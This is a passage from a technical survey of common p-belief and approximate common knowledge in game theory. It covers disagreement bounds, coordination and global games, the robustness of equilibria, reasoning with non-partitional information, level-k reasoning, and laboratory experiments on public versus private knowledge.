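Both opinions therefore lie in an interval of length 1 − r, which is 2(1 − p). If it is weak common 0.95-belief that one person says 70%, the other must say between 60% and 80%. The bound gives no information when p is 1/2 or less.

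Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) halves the bound to 1 − p when D is common p-belief. In that case, both agents p-believe D throughout some p-evident event F. In every cell where i p-believes F, she also p-believes D, so part of the cell lies in D. Her probability for X is the same throughout a cell, so it is q_i in all of these cells, and nothing has to be cut away. The cells where i p-believes F then overlap with the cells where j p-believes F by at least p instead of 2p − 1, and the last step of the proof gives 1 − p. Neeman's bound is also informative at low values of p. For example, opinions that are common 0.4-belief differ by at most 0.6.

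Neeman shows with a three-state example that no bound smaller than 1 − p is possible. For p = 0.9, the states have probabilities 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Agent i's cells are {1,2} and {3}, agent j's are {1} and {2,3}, and X is {1,2}. At state 2, i is certain of X and j gives it a probability of 0.9. Both agents also give state 2 a probability of 0.9, so {2} is 0.9-evident and their opinions about X are common 0.9-belief there. These opinions differ by 0.1, which equals 1 − p.

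Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, ask how much of this depends on using probabilities. They give a second proof of Neeman's bound that compares probabilities instead of multiplying them. One of the two events "i p-believes F" and "j p-believes F" is at most as probable as the other. Suppose it is i's. Then any part of the overlap takes up at least as large a share of i's event as of j's. This comparison also makes sense for more general measures of belief, whose values can be at least partly ranked but need not be numbers. Pacuit and Yang use it to extend the theorem to such measures, which include several alternatives to probability that philosophers and computer scientists use.

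The bound of 2(1 − p) applies to trade as well. Suppose an asset is worth between $0 and $100, and it is weak common 0.99-belief that i values it at q_i dollars or more and j values it at q_j dollars or less. Then q_i can exceed q_j by at most $2, so a transaction cost above $2 would prevent the sale.

Morris also proves a partial converse. Suppose E is the intersection of an event that i can always recognise and an event that j can always recognise, and that E has finitely many states and positive probability. If E is not weak common p-belief at any state, then there is a quantity between 0 and 1 that i expects to be 1/2 + (1 − p)/4 and j expects to be 1/2 − (1 − p)/4 whenever E occurs. In Neeman's example, the event {2} isn't weak common p-belief for any p above 0.9. If a quantity is 1 at state 1, 1/2 at state 2 and 0 at state 3, then i expects 0.55 and j expects 0.45 at state 2. The converse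 is partial because it guarantees a gap of only (1 − p)/2, a quarter of the largest gap the theorem permits.

So agreement requires roughly weak common p-belief, while equilibrium in games depends on common p-belief. For example, the agents who learn roughly what the number is can't go together given their information, but it is still weak common 0.99-belief that the number isn't 0. If they disagreed about some probability by the same amount whenever the number wasn't 0, that amount could be at most 0.02.

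### Events that are almost public

Results about weak common p-belief have mostly assumed that there are at most countably many states. That excludes models in which the agents observe something continuous, such as a temperature, so that each exact state has probability 0. A 1997 article, *Common p-Belief*, treats the general case for common p-belief. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, relax the idea of a public event instead. They define *(δ, ε)-common knowledge* on an event B, not at a single state. An event A is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on B if:

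- for each agent, there is an event that she can always recognise and that differs from B, in either direction, by a probability of at most δ·Pr(B);
- the part of B that lies outside A has a probability of at most ε·Pr(B).

δ measures how far B is from being public, and ε measures how far B is from lying inside A. If both are 0, B is a public event inside A, so A is common knowledge on B.

This notion also has two equivalent iterated forms: one alternates between the agents, and the other refers to both at every level. With p-belief, the alternating form gives the weaker notion of iterated p-belief. Pawlowitsch and colleagues count this equivalence as an advantage of their definition, but it follows partly from the definition itself, which sets a separate condition for each agent, so the same event B can serve at every level.

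Their main theorem also covers ranges of opinion, since in a continuous model any exact opinion may have probability 0. Suppose it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on B that i's probability for some event lies between a_i and b_i and that j's lies between a_j and b_j, where 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. Then some number in i's range and some number in j's range differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ). If each range is a single number, the two opinions themselves differ by at most this amount, which is 0.12/1.05, or about 0.11, when δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.02. If δ and ε are both 0, the ranges must overlap. The proof follows Neeman's, with an overlap of at least (1 − δ − ε)/(1 + δ).

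The new notion and weak common p-belief can each be converted into the other:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Weak common p-belief | (δ, ε)-common knowledge with δ = ε = (1 − p)/p |
| (δ, ε)-common knowledge, with δ ≤ 1/3 and 2ε + δ ≤ 1 | Weak common p-belief with p = (1 − max(δ, ε))/(1 + δ) |

Each conversion loses some precision. Weak common 0.9-belief becomes (1/9, 1/9)-common knowledge, and converting that back gives only weak common 0.8-belief. The direct bound on disagreement for weak common 0.9-belief is 0.2, but converting first and then applying the new theorem gives 0.3. So the new notion doesn't improve the bound where weak common p-belief already works. Its main benefit is covering models with a continuum of states.

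Pawlowitsch and colleagues also extend Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result about conversations that end in agreement. Suppose two people repeatedly tell each other their current expectation of a quantity X, but noise distorts every message. If the variance of the noise never exceeds ε, the average squared difference between their expectations is at most 2√(ε·Var(X)) in the limit. If X has a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 2, so their expectations typically end up within about 1.4 of each other.

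The proof assumes nothing else about the noise, so the result holds even if the channel distorts every message in the same way. If the noise averages zero and is independent across messages, the two people agree exactly in the limit. As their expectations settle down, each can average out the errors in the other's messages.

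## When do small departures from common knowledge change behaviour?

In the game where two agents each choose to go or stay, staying gives a payoff of 0, going together gives each agent 1, and going alone gives −2. An agent who thinks the other will go with probability x expects x − 2(1 − x) = 3x − 2 from going, so she should go if x is above 2/3. The amount of common knowledge the two can do without depends mainly on this threshold, usually written q.

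Any two-action game in which both going and both staying are strict equilibria has a threshold of this kind. Suppose going is worse than staying by l when the other agent stays, and better by g when the other agent goes. Then the threshold is q = l/(l + g). Here l is 2 and g is 1, so q is 2/3. If an agent who stays while the other goes also loses 2, g rises to 3 and q falls to 2/5.

An action is *risk dominant* if it is the better choice for someone who thinks the other agent is equally likely to go or stay. The term comes from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 work. Going is risk dominant when q is below 1/2, and staying is risk dominant when q is above 1/2. The risk-dominant action isn't always the one the agents would prefer to coordinate on. When q is 2/3, for example, staying is risk dominant, but both agents would be better off if they both went.

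### Where two agents can go together

Now suppose that in some states an agent would stay whatever the other did, and that each agent always knows whether she is in this position. Let E be the event that neither agent is in this position. Morris proves that both agents can go only in states where E is common q-belief.

To see why, take an equilibrium and let F be the event that both agents go. Whenever F occurs, each agent assigns probability at least q to the other going, since otherwise she would stay. She knows that she is going, so she also assigns F probability at least q. F is therefore q-evident. Since F is contained in E, E is common q-belief whenever F occurs.

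In one equilibrium that reaches this limit, each agent goes when she assigns probability at least q to E being common q-belief. Anyone who goes then thinks the other is at least q likely to go. Anyone who stays despite having the ordinary payoffs thinks the other is less than q likely to go, because otherwise adding her cell would give a larger q-evident event inside E, and none exists.

Iterated p-belief, which treats each chain of beliefs separately, is not enough. Morris shows this with a game where going together pays 9 each, going alone pays −10 and staying pays 0, so q is 10/19, or about 0.53. Each agent sees a signal, which is a whole number. These payoffs always apply, except that i would stay whatever j did if i's signal is 1. In a version with 20 low signals and an enormous number of higher ones, the prior makes it almost certain that both signals are high. The agents still stay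 at every signal:

- If j's signal is 1, j is about 95% sure that i's signal is also 1, so j stays. If i's signal is 2, i is about 95% sure that j's is 1, and stays too. The same reasoning works up to signal 20.
- If i's signal is 21, i thinks there is a 1/2 chance that j's is 21 and a 1/40 chance of each of the 20 low signals. Since j stays at all the low ones, i thinks j is at most 1/2 likely to go, and stays.
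- At each signal above that, an agent gives a probability of at most 21/41 to the other having a signal that the argument hasn't yet covered. As 21/41 is below 10/19, she stays.

Yet when both signals are above 20, it is iterated 0.9-belief that the ordinary payoffs apply. Each statement in the iteration, such as "i believes that j believes that i's signal isn't 1", is false at no more than one low signal. An agent who sees 21 gives that signal only a 1/40 chance, so she believes every such statement. But she loses 10 if any of the 20 low signals has occurred, and their combined probability is 1/2.

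Iterated q-belief does matter when agents learn by trial and error. Suppose each agent starts with some strategy and, from time to time, switches to the best reply to the other's current strategy. Morris proves that both keep choosing to go forever at exactly those states where the events on which they originally chose to go are iterated q-belief.

### Equilibria that survive

A similar argument covers games with any finite number of players and actions. In a *strict* equilibrium, any player who changed her action alone would do worse. There is therefore some p below 1 such that her action is still best whenever she gives a probability of at least p to the others playing theirs. Monderer and Samet proved that there is then an equilibrium in which everyone plays these actions whenever it is common p-belief that the payoffs are those of the game, whatever the players believe in other states.

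The proof requires every player who p-believes that the payoffs are common p-belief to do her part, then finds an equilibrium among the remaining choices. These players would do their part even without the requirement, because each assigns a probability of at least p to the others doing theirs, which makes her own action best.

If it is very likely beforehand that payoffs will be common p-belief, with p close to 1, players can almost always act as they would under common knowledge. For equilibria that aren't strict, this may hold only if players accept payoffs slightly below the best they could get. Monderer and Samet's later article, *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information*, shows that a measure of closeness based on common belief is the loosest one that preserves equilibria in this way.

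Level-N knowledge gives no such guarantee, because an agent can still think it likely that the other is one step nearer to a state with different payoffs. In the mail game, it is never even common 1/2-belief that Rowena and Colin are playing game b, however many messages arrive. If there is only a single message, which is lost one time in ten, then once it arrives it is common 0.9-belief that they are playing game b. That is above the threshold of 2/3, so they can choose B.

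The theorem requires finitely many actions. Morris and Shin imagine two generals in peacetime who want to meet at the same point on a long street. They would prefer the open-air bar at one end when it is dry and the restaurant at the other end when it is wet. The general who lives there sees the weather. The visitor has a forecast that is right 99% of the time in either weather, so the weather is common 0.99-belief.

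Each general's best choice is the average of the points where the other might be, weighted by probability. If the visitor's plan leaves a distance D between his dry and wet points, the local general's best plan leaves 0.98D between hers, and his best reply to that leaves 0.98 × 0.98D. Both plans can be best replies to each other only if D is 0, so in equilibrium the generals ignore the weather and always go to the same point. If they could choose only the bar or the restaurant, a 1% doubt wouldn't change anyone's choice. When they can choose any point, each reply shrinks the distance by 2%, and repeated replies shrink it towards zero.

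### When the payoffs are probably as expected

An observer may know that the payoffs are very likely those of a certain game without knowing what is common p-belief among the players. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which of that game's equilibria survive when this is all the observer knows. They call an equilibrium *robust* if every game with the same players and actions, and almost always the same payoffs, has an equilibrium in which the players behave in nearly the same way.

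For two agents, the answer depends on how an event's prior probability relates to the probability that it is common p-belief. Let E be the event that both agents have the ordinary payoffs, and let δ be the prior probability that E fails. We can find the states where E is common p-belief by first removing those where E fails, then repeatedly removing any cell whose owner gives the remaining states a probability below p, until no such cell is left.

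When a cell is removed, more than a fraction 1 − p of it had already been removed, so the new part is less than p/(1 − p) times the old part. Each removed state lies in one cell of each agent, and one of those two cells has already been removed, so the state can count in an old part only once. If N is the total probability of the newly removed states, then N ≤ (δ + N) × p/(1 − p). When p is below 1/2, solving for N shows that all the removed states together have a probability of at most δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

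In the version of the generals' game where both lose 2 if only one attacks, the threshold q is 2/5. With p equal to 2/5, this bound is 3δ. So if the enemy is prepared 1% of the time, the generals have an equilibrium in which they attack together at least 97% of the time, whatever their system of messages.

When p is 1/2 or more, the removals need not shrink, and they can cover every state however small δ is. Morris and Shin show that endless confirmations have this effect even if the enemy is hardly ever prepared, as long as messages are lost even more rarely.

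Kajii and Morris conclude that almost every game with two players and two actions each has exactly one robust equilibrium. If the game has two strict equilibria, the robust one is the risk-dominant one. With more players, their condition for robustness is stricter. Each player's equilibrium action must be best whenever she assigns at least a certain threshold probability to the others playing theirs, and the players' thresholds must add up to less than 1. If ten players have the same threshold, it must be below 1/10.

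An equilibrium can fail to be robust even if it is strict and the game has no other. In Kajii and Morris's example, three players sit in a ring, and each chooses Heads, Tails or Safe. Safe always gives a payoff of 1/4. Heads and Tails give 1 if the player's neighbour makes the opposite choice, −1 if the neighbour makes the same choice and 0 if the neighbour chooses Safe. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses Safe. But suppose that on rare occasions one player is bound to choose Heads. A player who is more than 5/8 sure that her neighbour has chosen Heads does better with Tails, and the next player then does better with Heads. Under some information structures, these responses spread until nobody ever chooses Safe. Every strict equilibrium survives, however, if the players' signals are independent or the number of states has a fixed limit.

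### A little private noise

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that caution can spread in much the same way without messages when players have slightly inaccurate information about the payoffs. Economists call models like theirs *global games*. In *Global Games* (2000), Morris and Shin explain one in which two players decide whether to invest. A player who doesn't invest gets 0. A player who invests gets θ (theta) if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, so q is 1 − θ.

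If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest. Suppose instead that each player sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus an independent, normally distributed error, and has no other information about which values of θ are more likely. A player whose signal is x expects θ to be x on average, so her expected payoff from investing is x minus the probability that the other player won't invest.

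A player with a signal below 0 expects to lose by investing even if the other invests, so she doesn't. If her signal is just above 0, she thinks there is almost a 1/2 chance that the other's is below 0. She therefore expects to lose too. With errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, this rules out investing at any signal below 0.15. The same reasoning from the other end shows that she should invest at any signal above 0.85, and each round of deletion narrows the gap:

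| Round | Nobody invests below | Everybody invests above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The two limits meet at 1/2. If both players invest only when their signals are above the same cutoff, a player whose signal x is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to be above or below it. She therefore expects x − 1/2 from investing, and she is indifferent only if x is 1/2. So in the only equilibrium, each player invests when her signal is above 1/2, which is where investing becomes risk dominant.

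The cutoff is the same however small the errors are. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.006 and both players see 0.4. They are at least 99% sure that θ is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that both are this sure, and so on for ten levels. If it were common knowledge that θ was above 0.2, both could invest in equilibrium. With the errors, neither invests, although each would earn about 0.4 if both did. For any p above 1/2, it is never common p-belief that θ is above 0.2, or above any other number.

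Players can reach this equilibrium without thinking through all the rounds. In a version with very many players, the payoff from investing is θ − 1 plus the proportion of the others who invest. A player who assumes that every proportion is equally likely expects a payoff of x − 1/2 from investing, and so makes the same choices as in the equilibrium.

The result depends on the players having little public information. Suppose they also see a public estimate of θ whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. There is still only one equilibrium if the standard deviation of private errors is 0.02, but there can be several if it is 0.05. Even when there is only one, the public estimate affects players' decisions more than their estimates of θ. In one case, two players with private signals of 0.5 would both invest if the public estimate were 0.6 and neither would if it were 0.4, although their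 private signals are so accurate that they would give the public estimate little weight when estimating θ.

Morris and Shin think this may be why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers announce something obvious. They also cite Michael Chwe's finding about Super Bowl advertising, which has an unusually high price per viewer. The advertisers who pay extra for a large audience tend to sell things that people want more if others buy them too, such as computers and beer.

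*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) lists the criticism that market prices are themselves public signals, which can bring back multiple equilibria. In games with more than two actions, small errors can still leave a single equilibrium, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed.

### Small changes that can select any outcome

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that small changes in beliefs can also lead to outcomes other than the risk-dominant one, which weakens the case for predicting it. They take the investment game with θ at 0.4 and replace common knowledge of θ with messages like those in the mail game. Beforehand, θ is equally likely to be 0.4 or some other value. One player sees which it is, and the computers start exchanging messages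 only if it is 0.4. Each message has a one-half chance of being lost.

If the other value of θ is −0.4, nobody ever invests. If it is 1.2, where investing is best whatever the other player does, everybody always invests. In both cases, a player who knows that θ is 0.4 thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the other player is one step behind. At 0.4, q is 0.6, so she does what the player one step behind would do. After many messages, the players in both versions have many levels of knowledge that θ is 0.4, but the only rationalisable action is not to invest in the first version and to invest in the second.

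The theorem extends this to any rationalisable action in any game with finitely many states. For every number k, some model contains a player whose first k levels of belief are almost the same as the original player's, and for whom that action is the only rationalisable one. It remains the only one if her beliefs change slightly again. The theorem assumes that, for each action, some possible payoffs make it the best choice whatever the others do.

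The proof builds up the levels of belief one at a time. Suppose an action is a player's only best reply to some belief about the payoffs and about what the other player will do. For each action the other player might take, the proof substitutes a version of that player who is certain that the payoffs make that action best whatever the first player does. The first player's beliefs about the payoffs are unchanged, but she can now expect only one action from each version of the other player. Her own action is therefore the only rationalisable one. Repeating the step preserves more levels of belief.

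Weinstein and Yildiz infer that several outcomes are possible only at the boundaries between sets of beliefs that each allow just one. Economists often use an extra criterion, such as risk dominance, to choose between equilibria. A researcher who can observe only finitely many levels of belief, with some error, can't rule out nearby models in which that criterion would select a different outcome, so the only robust predictions are those that hold for every rationalisable action.

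How damaging this is depends partly on what counts as a small change. Kajii and Morris count a change as small only if the payoffs are almost certain before players receive any private information. The version in which everybody invests fails this test, because at that stage θ has a probability of 1/2 of being 1.2. Weinstein and Yildiz reply, much as critics of the common prior do, that many situations have no such earlier stage.

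They accept that a researcher with a real prior can say more. Suppose she thinks it 80% likely that θ = 0.4 is common knowledge and gives each of the two message systems a 10% chance of being in use. If she learns that a player has ten levels of knowledge that θ is 0.4, she should be more than 99.9% sure that it is common knowledge, because message exchanges rarely last that long. She can then use whatever criterion she likes.

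Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that the assumption about payoffs amounts to giving up all common knowledge of them, which in many settings is a stricter test than a prediction needs to pass. Keeping some kinds of common knowledge makes little difference, however. In *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz prove a similar result for infinitely repeated games. Even if players still have common knowledge that they are repeating a game with a given discount rate, small changes in beliefs can select any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what she could guarantee herself.

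More recently, Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, study which predictions still hold approximately after small changes to a model that already includes private information. They suppose that the analyst knows each player's hierarchy of beliefs only approximately and doesn't know how the hierarchies are correlated. They ask whether every nearby game has an equilibrium close to the one the analyst predicts. Players in these games may coordinate through hidden signals that don't change their beliefs about the game. Morris and Ui's sufficient condition uses a generalised *potential*, a single function that tracks what each player gains by switching actions. In the game of going or staying, the potential is l if both stay, g if both go, and 0 otherwise, and it is highest at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

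Heifetz and Kets (2018) dispute a different part of Weinstein and Yildiz's argument in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*. Changing beliefs at very high levels selects an outcome only if the players reason that far. Heifetz and Kets argue that several outcomes can remain possible if the model allows for a little naivety.

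## What if agents make mistakes or stop reasoning early?

Most of the agents discussed so far draw every inference their information allows and follow each chain of "she thinks that I think" to its end. Real people overlook evidence and lose track after a few steps. Some of these failings invalidate the results about betting and agreement, some don't affect them, and a few help people coordinate.

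### Information that doesn't form a partition

Economists usually assume that everyone reasons like Sherlock Holmes, who treated a dog's silence in the night as a clue. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first circulated in 1989), Geanakoplos suggests that most people are more like Dr Watson.

One of Geanakoplos's examples has two states. In state a, the ozone layer is disintegrating, and in state b it isn't. A disintegrating layer would emit gamma rays, which would surprise scientists and lead them to the cause. But if there were no rays, nobody would notice their absence, because nobody had thought to look for them. So P(a) = {a} and P(b) = {a,b}. These sets don't form a partition, because they overlap without being equal. A perfect reasoner in state b would realise that she would have seen gamma rays in state a, and would rule it out.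 Her possibility sets would be {a} and {b}, which do form a partition.

The same pattern fits a gambler who hears when his horse is winning but ignores news that it is losing. It also fits a mathematician who knows a statement is true once she finds a proof, but can't conclude from the lack of a proof that it is false.

The partition model also fits badly with anyone who is unsure of mathematical or logical facts. Suppose someone doesn't know whether a certain large number is prime. If it is, it is prime in every logically possible state, so the model implies that she already knows it. Geanakoplos's wider model, which allows possibility sets to overlap, has the same implication, since his agents still know every event that contains an event they know. To describe her doubt, a modeller would have to include states that can't occur.

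In Geanakoplos's model, agents still choose the action with the highest expected payoff, but they take their information at face value and don't notice their own errors. The public-event test for common knowledge still works as long as nobody rules out the true state.

These mistakes can also be described as reasoning perfectly from the wrong prior. Suppose the two ozone states are equally likely. Scientists who see no gamma rays then behave like perfect reasoners who think three cases are equally likely: a disintegrating layer with rays, a disintegrating layer without rays (which can't happen), and an intact layer without rays. Geanakoplos, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel proved that every agent in the model behaves like someone who has a partition but the wrong prior. People who start with a common prior can therefore act as if their priors differed, which makes it less surprising that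 some of them bet.

### Three doctors

Whether an error does harm depends on its pattern, as three imaginary doctors, Q, R and S, illustrate. Q and R each have a patient who may have either, both or neither of two antibodies. These four states are equally likely. In the state GB, for example, the patient has the first antibody but not the second. Operating is worth 3 if both antibodies are present and −2 otherwise, and not operating is worth 0. A doctor with no test results expects (3 − 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −3/4 from operating, so he doesn't operate.

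Doctor Q takes in good results and ignores bad ones. Doctor R remembers both results when they match, because the pattern is simple. After GB he remembers only that the first result was good, and after BG he remembers nothing.

| True state | GG | GB | BG | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q considers possible | GG | GG, GB | GG, BG | all four |
| Q operates | yes | yes | yes | no |
| R considers possible | GG | GG, GB | all four | BB |
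| R operates | yes | yes | no | no |

At GB, each doctor expects (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2 from operating, so he operates. Q averages −1/4 over the four states, which is worse than if he had never ordered the tests. R makes mistakes too, but he averages 1/4, so the tests help him.

Doctor S has a different patient, who has one of three equally likely conditions, a, b or c. The operation is worth 3 for condition c and −2 for the others. If the condition is b, S rules out a and expects 1/2 from operating. Otherwise he rules out nothing and expects −1/3. So he operates only when the condition is b, the operation always fails, and his average payoff is −2/3.

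Geanakoplos uses three conditions to separate harmless errors from harmful ones:

- **Nondelusion.** The agent always considers the true state possible. All three doctors do.
- **Knowing that you know.** If the agent knows something, she would also know it in every state she considers possible. S breaks this condition. At b, he knows that the condition isn't a, but he thinks it might be c, and at c he wouldn't know this.
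- **Nested.** Whenever two of the agent's possibility sets overlap, one contains the other. Q breaks this condition, because {GG,GB} and {GG,BG} share only GG.

Nested sets correspond to an orderly memory. The agent may recall more or fewer facts on different occasions, but always in the same order, as when R never remembers the second result without the first.

An agent who meets all three conditions does at least as well on average as she would with any coarser partition, whatever decision she faces. If she violates any of them, she would do better knowing less in at least one decision.

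### Which mistakes lead to bets and disagreements?

The proof of the non-speculation theorem requires only that each agent do at least as well on average as she would by always playing safe. Geanakoplos shows that the theorem therefore holds if every agent satisfies nondelusion, knowing that you know, and nestedness. Conversely, if one agent violates any of these conditions, there are payoffs and opponents with ordinary partitions for which somebody speculates.

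The ozone pattern meets all three conditions. Suppose an agent with this pattern can take a bet that pays her 1 in state a and costs her 1/2 in state b, and the states are equally likely. In state a she knows she will win, and in state b she considers both states possible and expects to gain (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4, so she always accepts. An opponent with no information would expect to lose 1/4 and would decline, so ignoring bad news doesn't necessarily make someone easy to exploit.

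Doctor S is easier to exploit. If he can bet on the operation at the same payoffs, a colleague who knows nothing can always safely take the other side, because S accepts only at b, where the colleague wins 2. But neither can be sure the bet will go ahead, since S thinks the condition might be c, where he would decline.

If the agents' actions are common knowledge, weaker conditions are enough to prevent speculation. These involve giving a weight to each of an agent's possibility sets. An agent is *balanced* if, for every event that is self-evident to her, the weights can be chosen so that the sets containing any given state have weights adding up to 1 if the state is in the event and 0 if it is not. She is *positively balanced* if this can be done without negative weights. An agent whose possibility sets form a partition meets both conditions, with a weight of 1 on each cell inside the event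 and 0 on the rest.

Suppose it is public that Q's patient has at least one antibody, which leaves GG, GB and BG. {GG,GB} is the only set left that contains GB, and {GG,BG} is the only one that contains BG, so each must have a weight of 1. GG is in both sets, which gives it a total of 2, so {GG} must have a weight of −1 to bring the total back to 1. Q is therefore balanced, but the negative weight means it is not positively balanced.

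A colleague with no other information now offers Q the bet that pays Q 3 if both antibodies are present and costs him 2 if not. Q accepts in all three states, so it is common knowledge that they are betting. Yet he loses 1/3 on average, because with his weights the total over the three states is (3 − 2) + (3 − 2) − 3 = −1. The bet looks profitable to Q on each of his three possibility sets, but the total subtracts one of them, which leaves a loss.

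The two still can't agree to disagree about an exact number. If Q's expectation of some quantity is k in every state, the average difference between the quantity and k is zero in each of his possibility sets. Adding and subtracting these zeros gives zero, so the overall average is also k, and his colleague must say k too.

An agent who isn't balanced can disagree with someone even when their opinions are common knowledge. Suppose an illness is equally likely to be mild, moderate or severe. If it is mild, an agent rules out severe, and otherwise she rules out mild. Either way, she is left with moderate and one other possibility, so she always gives moderate a probability of 1/2. Someone with no information always gives it 1/3. Both can know this in advance, and neither will change their mind.

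| What the agents can't do | Conditions needed, besides nondelusion |
|---|---|
| Speculate in equilibrium | Knowing that you know, and nested |
| Speculate when their actions are common knowledge | Positively balanced |
| Agree to disagree | Balanced |

The conditions in each row are both necessary and sufficient. Samet had proved in 1987 that agents can't agree to disagree if they satisfy nondelusion and knowing that you know, even if they don't know what they don't know. Geanakoplos's result includes Samet's, because those two conditions imply that an agent is balanced. Nondelusion and nestedness imply that she is positively balanced.

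The results also extend to markets where traders learn from prices. If every trader satisfies the three conditions in the first row, and the only possible gain from trading is speculative, nobody trades. Geanakoplos also extends a theorem of Richard McKelvey and Talbot Page. Under the same three conditions, if the average of the agents' opinions is common knowledge, all the opinions must be equal.

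These agents misread events in the world, but in equilibrium they don't misread one another's strategies. Geanakoplos points out that they can't be expected to reach an equilibrium by introspection alone, though they might still settle on one as an agreement that nobody wants to break.

### Stopping after a few steps

*Level-k* models describe people who reason correctly for a limited number of steps. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the game of guessing two thirds of the average, modelers commonly assume that level-0 players guess 50 on average. Level 1 then guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22.

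In a *cognitive hierarchy* model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels, not only the level just below her own. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the model in 2004 and found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted many experiments. With that average, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She guesses two thirds of (0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3), or about 27.

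Tomasz Strzalecki showed in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) that players with limited depth can coordinate in the mail game, where perfect reasoners never coordinate, however many messages they exchange. We can see how in a level-k version with the same payoffs and the same 10% chance of losing each message as before. Suppose level-0 players choose B, the cinema, whenever they know it is game b. The table gives the lowest number on the screen at which each player chooses B.

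| Level | Rowena | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

A level-1 Rowena who sees 1 thinks there is a 10/19 chance that Colin sees 0 and will stay at home, so she stays at home too. If she sees 2, Colin must have received at least one message, so she expects him to go. Both players' thresholds for going rise by one with every two levels of reasoning. The thresholds are finite at any level, so the players will always go to the cinema if enough messages get through.

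Two level-4 players both go if at least five messages arrive, which happens in 59% of cases of game b. Perfect reasoners never go, so limited reasoning makes both players better off on average. But if exactly four messages arrive, Rowena sees 3, Colin sees 2, and she goes alone because she expects him to be at level 3, one step behind her, when he is also at level 4.

The example also depends heavily on what level-0 players do. If they always stayed at home, or tossed a coin, level-1 players would stay at home, and so would everyone above them. A shallow player coordinates only if her reasoning starts from the assumption that someone will go. Similarly, in the theoretical model in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination* (Ferreira, Santos and Pequito, 2021), both level-k reasoning and a bias towards optimism make coordination more common.

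### How many steps do people take?

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel had groups of students play the single-prize version of the guessing game. The average first guess was about 37, and many guesses were near 33 or 22. Hardly anybody guessed close to 0, although guesses fell when the groups played again.

A guess of 22 doesn't prove that someone can't think further, because a student who has worked out that 0 is the equilibrium should still guess higher if she thinks the others haven't. Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) measured beliefs about other people's rationality more directly, using games in which four players form a ring. Each player's payoff depends on the next player's action, and player 4's depends on player 1's. Player 4 has a dominant action.

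Kneeland used two versions of the game that differed only in player 4's payoffs, so player 4 had a different dominant action in each. Player 3's own payoffs were the same in both versions, but she had a reason to act differently in each if she thought player 4 would optimise. Player 2 had a reason to change her action only if she thought player 3 would work this out, and player 1 needed one more step of reasoning. The method assumes that people who don't reason as far as player 4 ignore the change in player 4's payoffs.

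Kneeland estimated that 93% of participants optimised, 71% also believed that others did, 44% went one step further, and 22% went at least one step beyond that. Because the share falls considerably with each step, arguments that need many steps, such as the one that stops the sons from exchanging envelopes, are unlikely to predict what most people do. Common knowledge of optimisation is even less likely to describe such a group.

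Laboratory tests of global games support the same conclusion. Frank Heinemann, Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), had groups decide whether to attack a currency. Some groups were publicly told its true strength, while in others each person saw only a private, slightly inaccurate signal of it. Theory predicts several possible outcomes with public information and only one with private signals. Most people in both treatments attacked only when the strength or signal they saw was on one side of a cutoff. Groups with public information attacked somewhat more often, but their behaviour wasn't noticeably harder to predict, so the sharp contrast between one equilibrium and many didn't appear.

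### Do people treat public news differently?

In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues tested whether people distinguish common knowledge from a few levels of shared knowledge. According to Pacific Standard, they ran four experiments with 1,033 people. Participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls alone for a sure profit or work with the butcher to make hot dogs for a higher one. In one version, the rolls paid 1 and the hot dogs paid 1.1 on a good day, but a baker who tried to make hot dogs alone got nothing.

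The baker always learned that it was a good day for hot dogs. What she learned about the butcher varied:

- **Private knowledge:** a messenger tells her the price but can't say what the butcher knows.
- **Secondary knowledge:** the messenger says that the butcher knows the price too, but doesn't know that she does.
- **Tertiary knowledge:** the butcher will learn the price and learn that she knows it, but not that she knows he will know.
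- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

In New Savanna's *Common/mutual knowledge in the laboratory* (2015), Thomas reports that about 15% of people tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, gives about 10% for private knowledge and just under half for shared knowledge. Either way, the loudspeaker made a large difference, while an extra level of shared knowledge made almost none.

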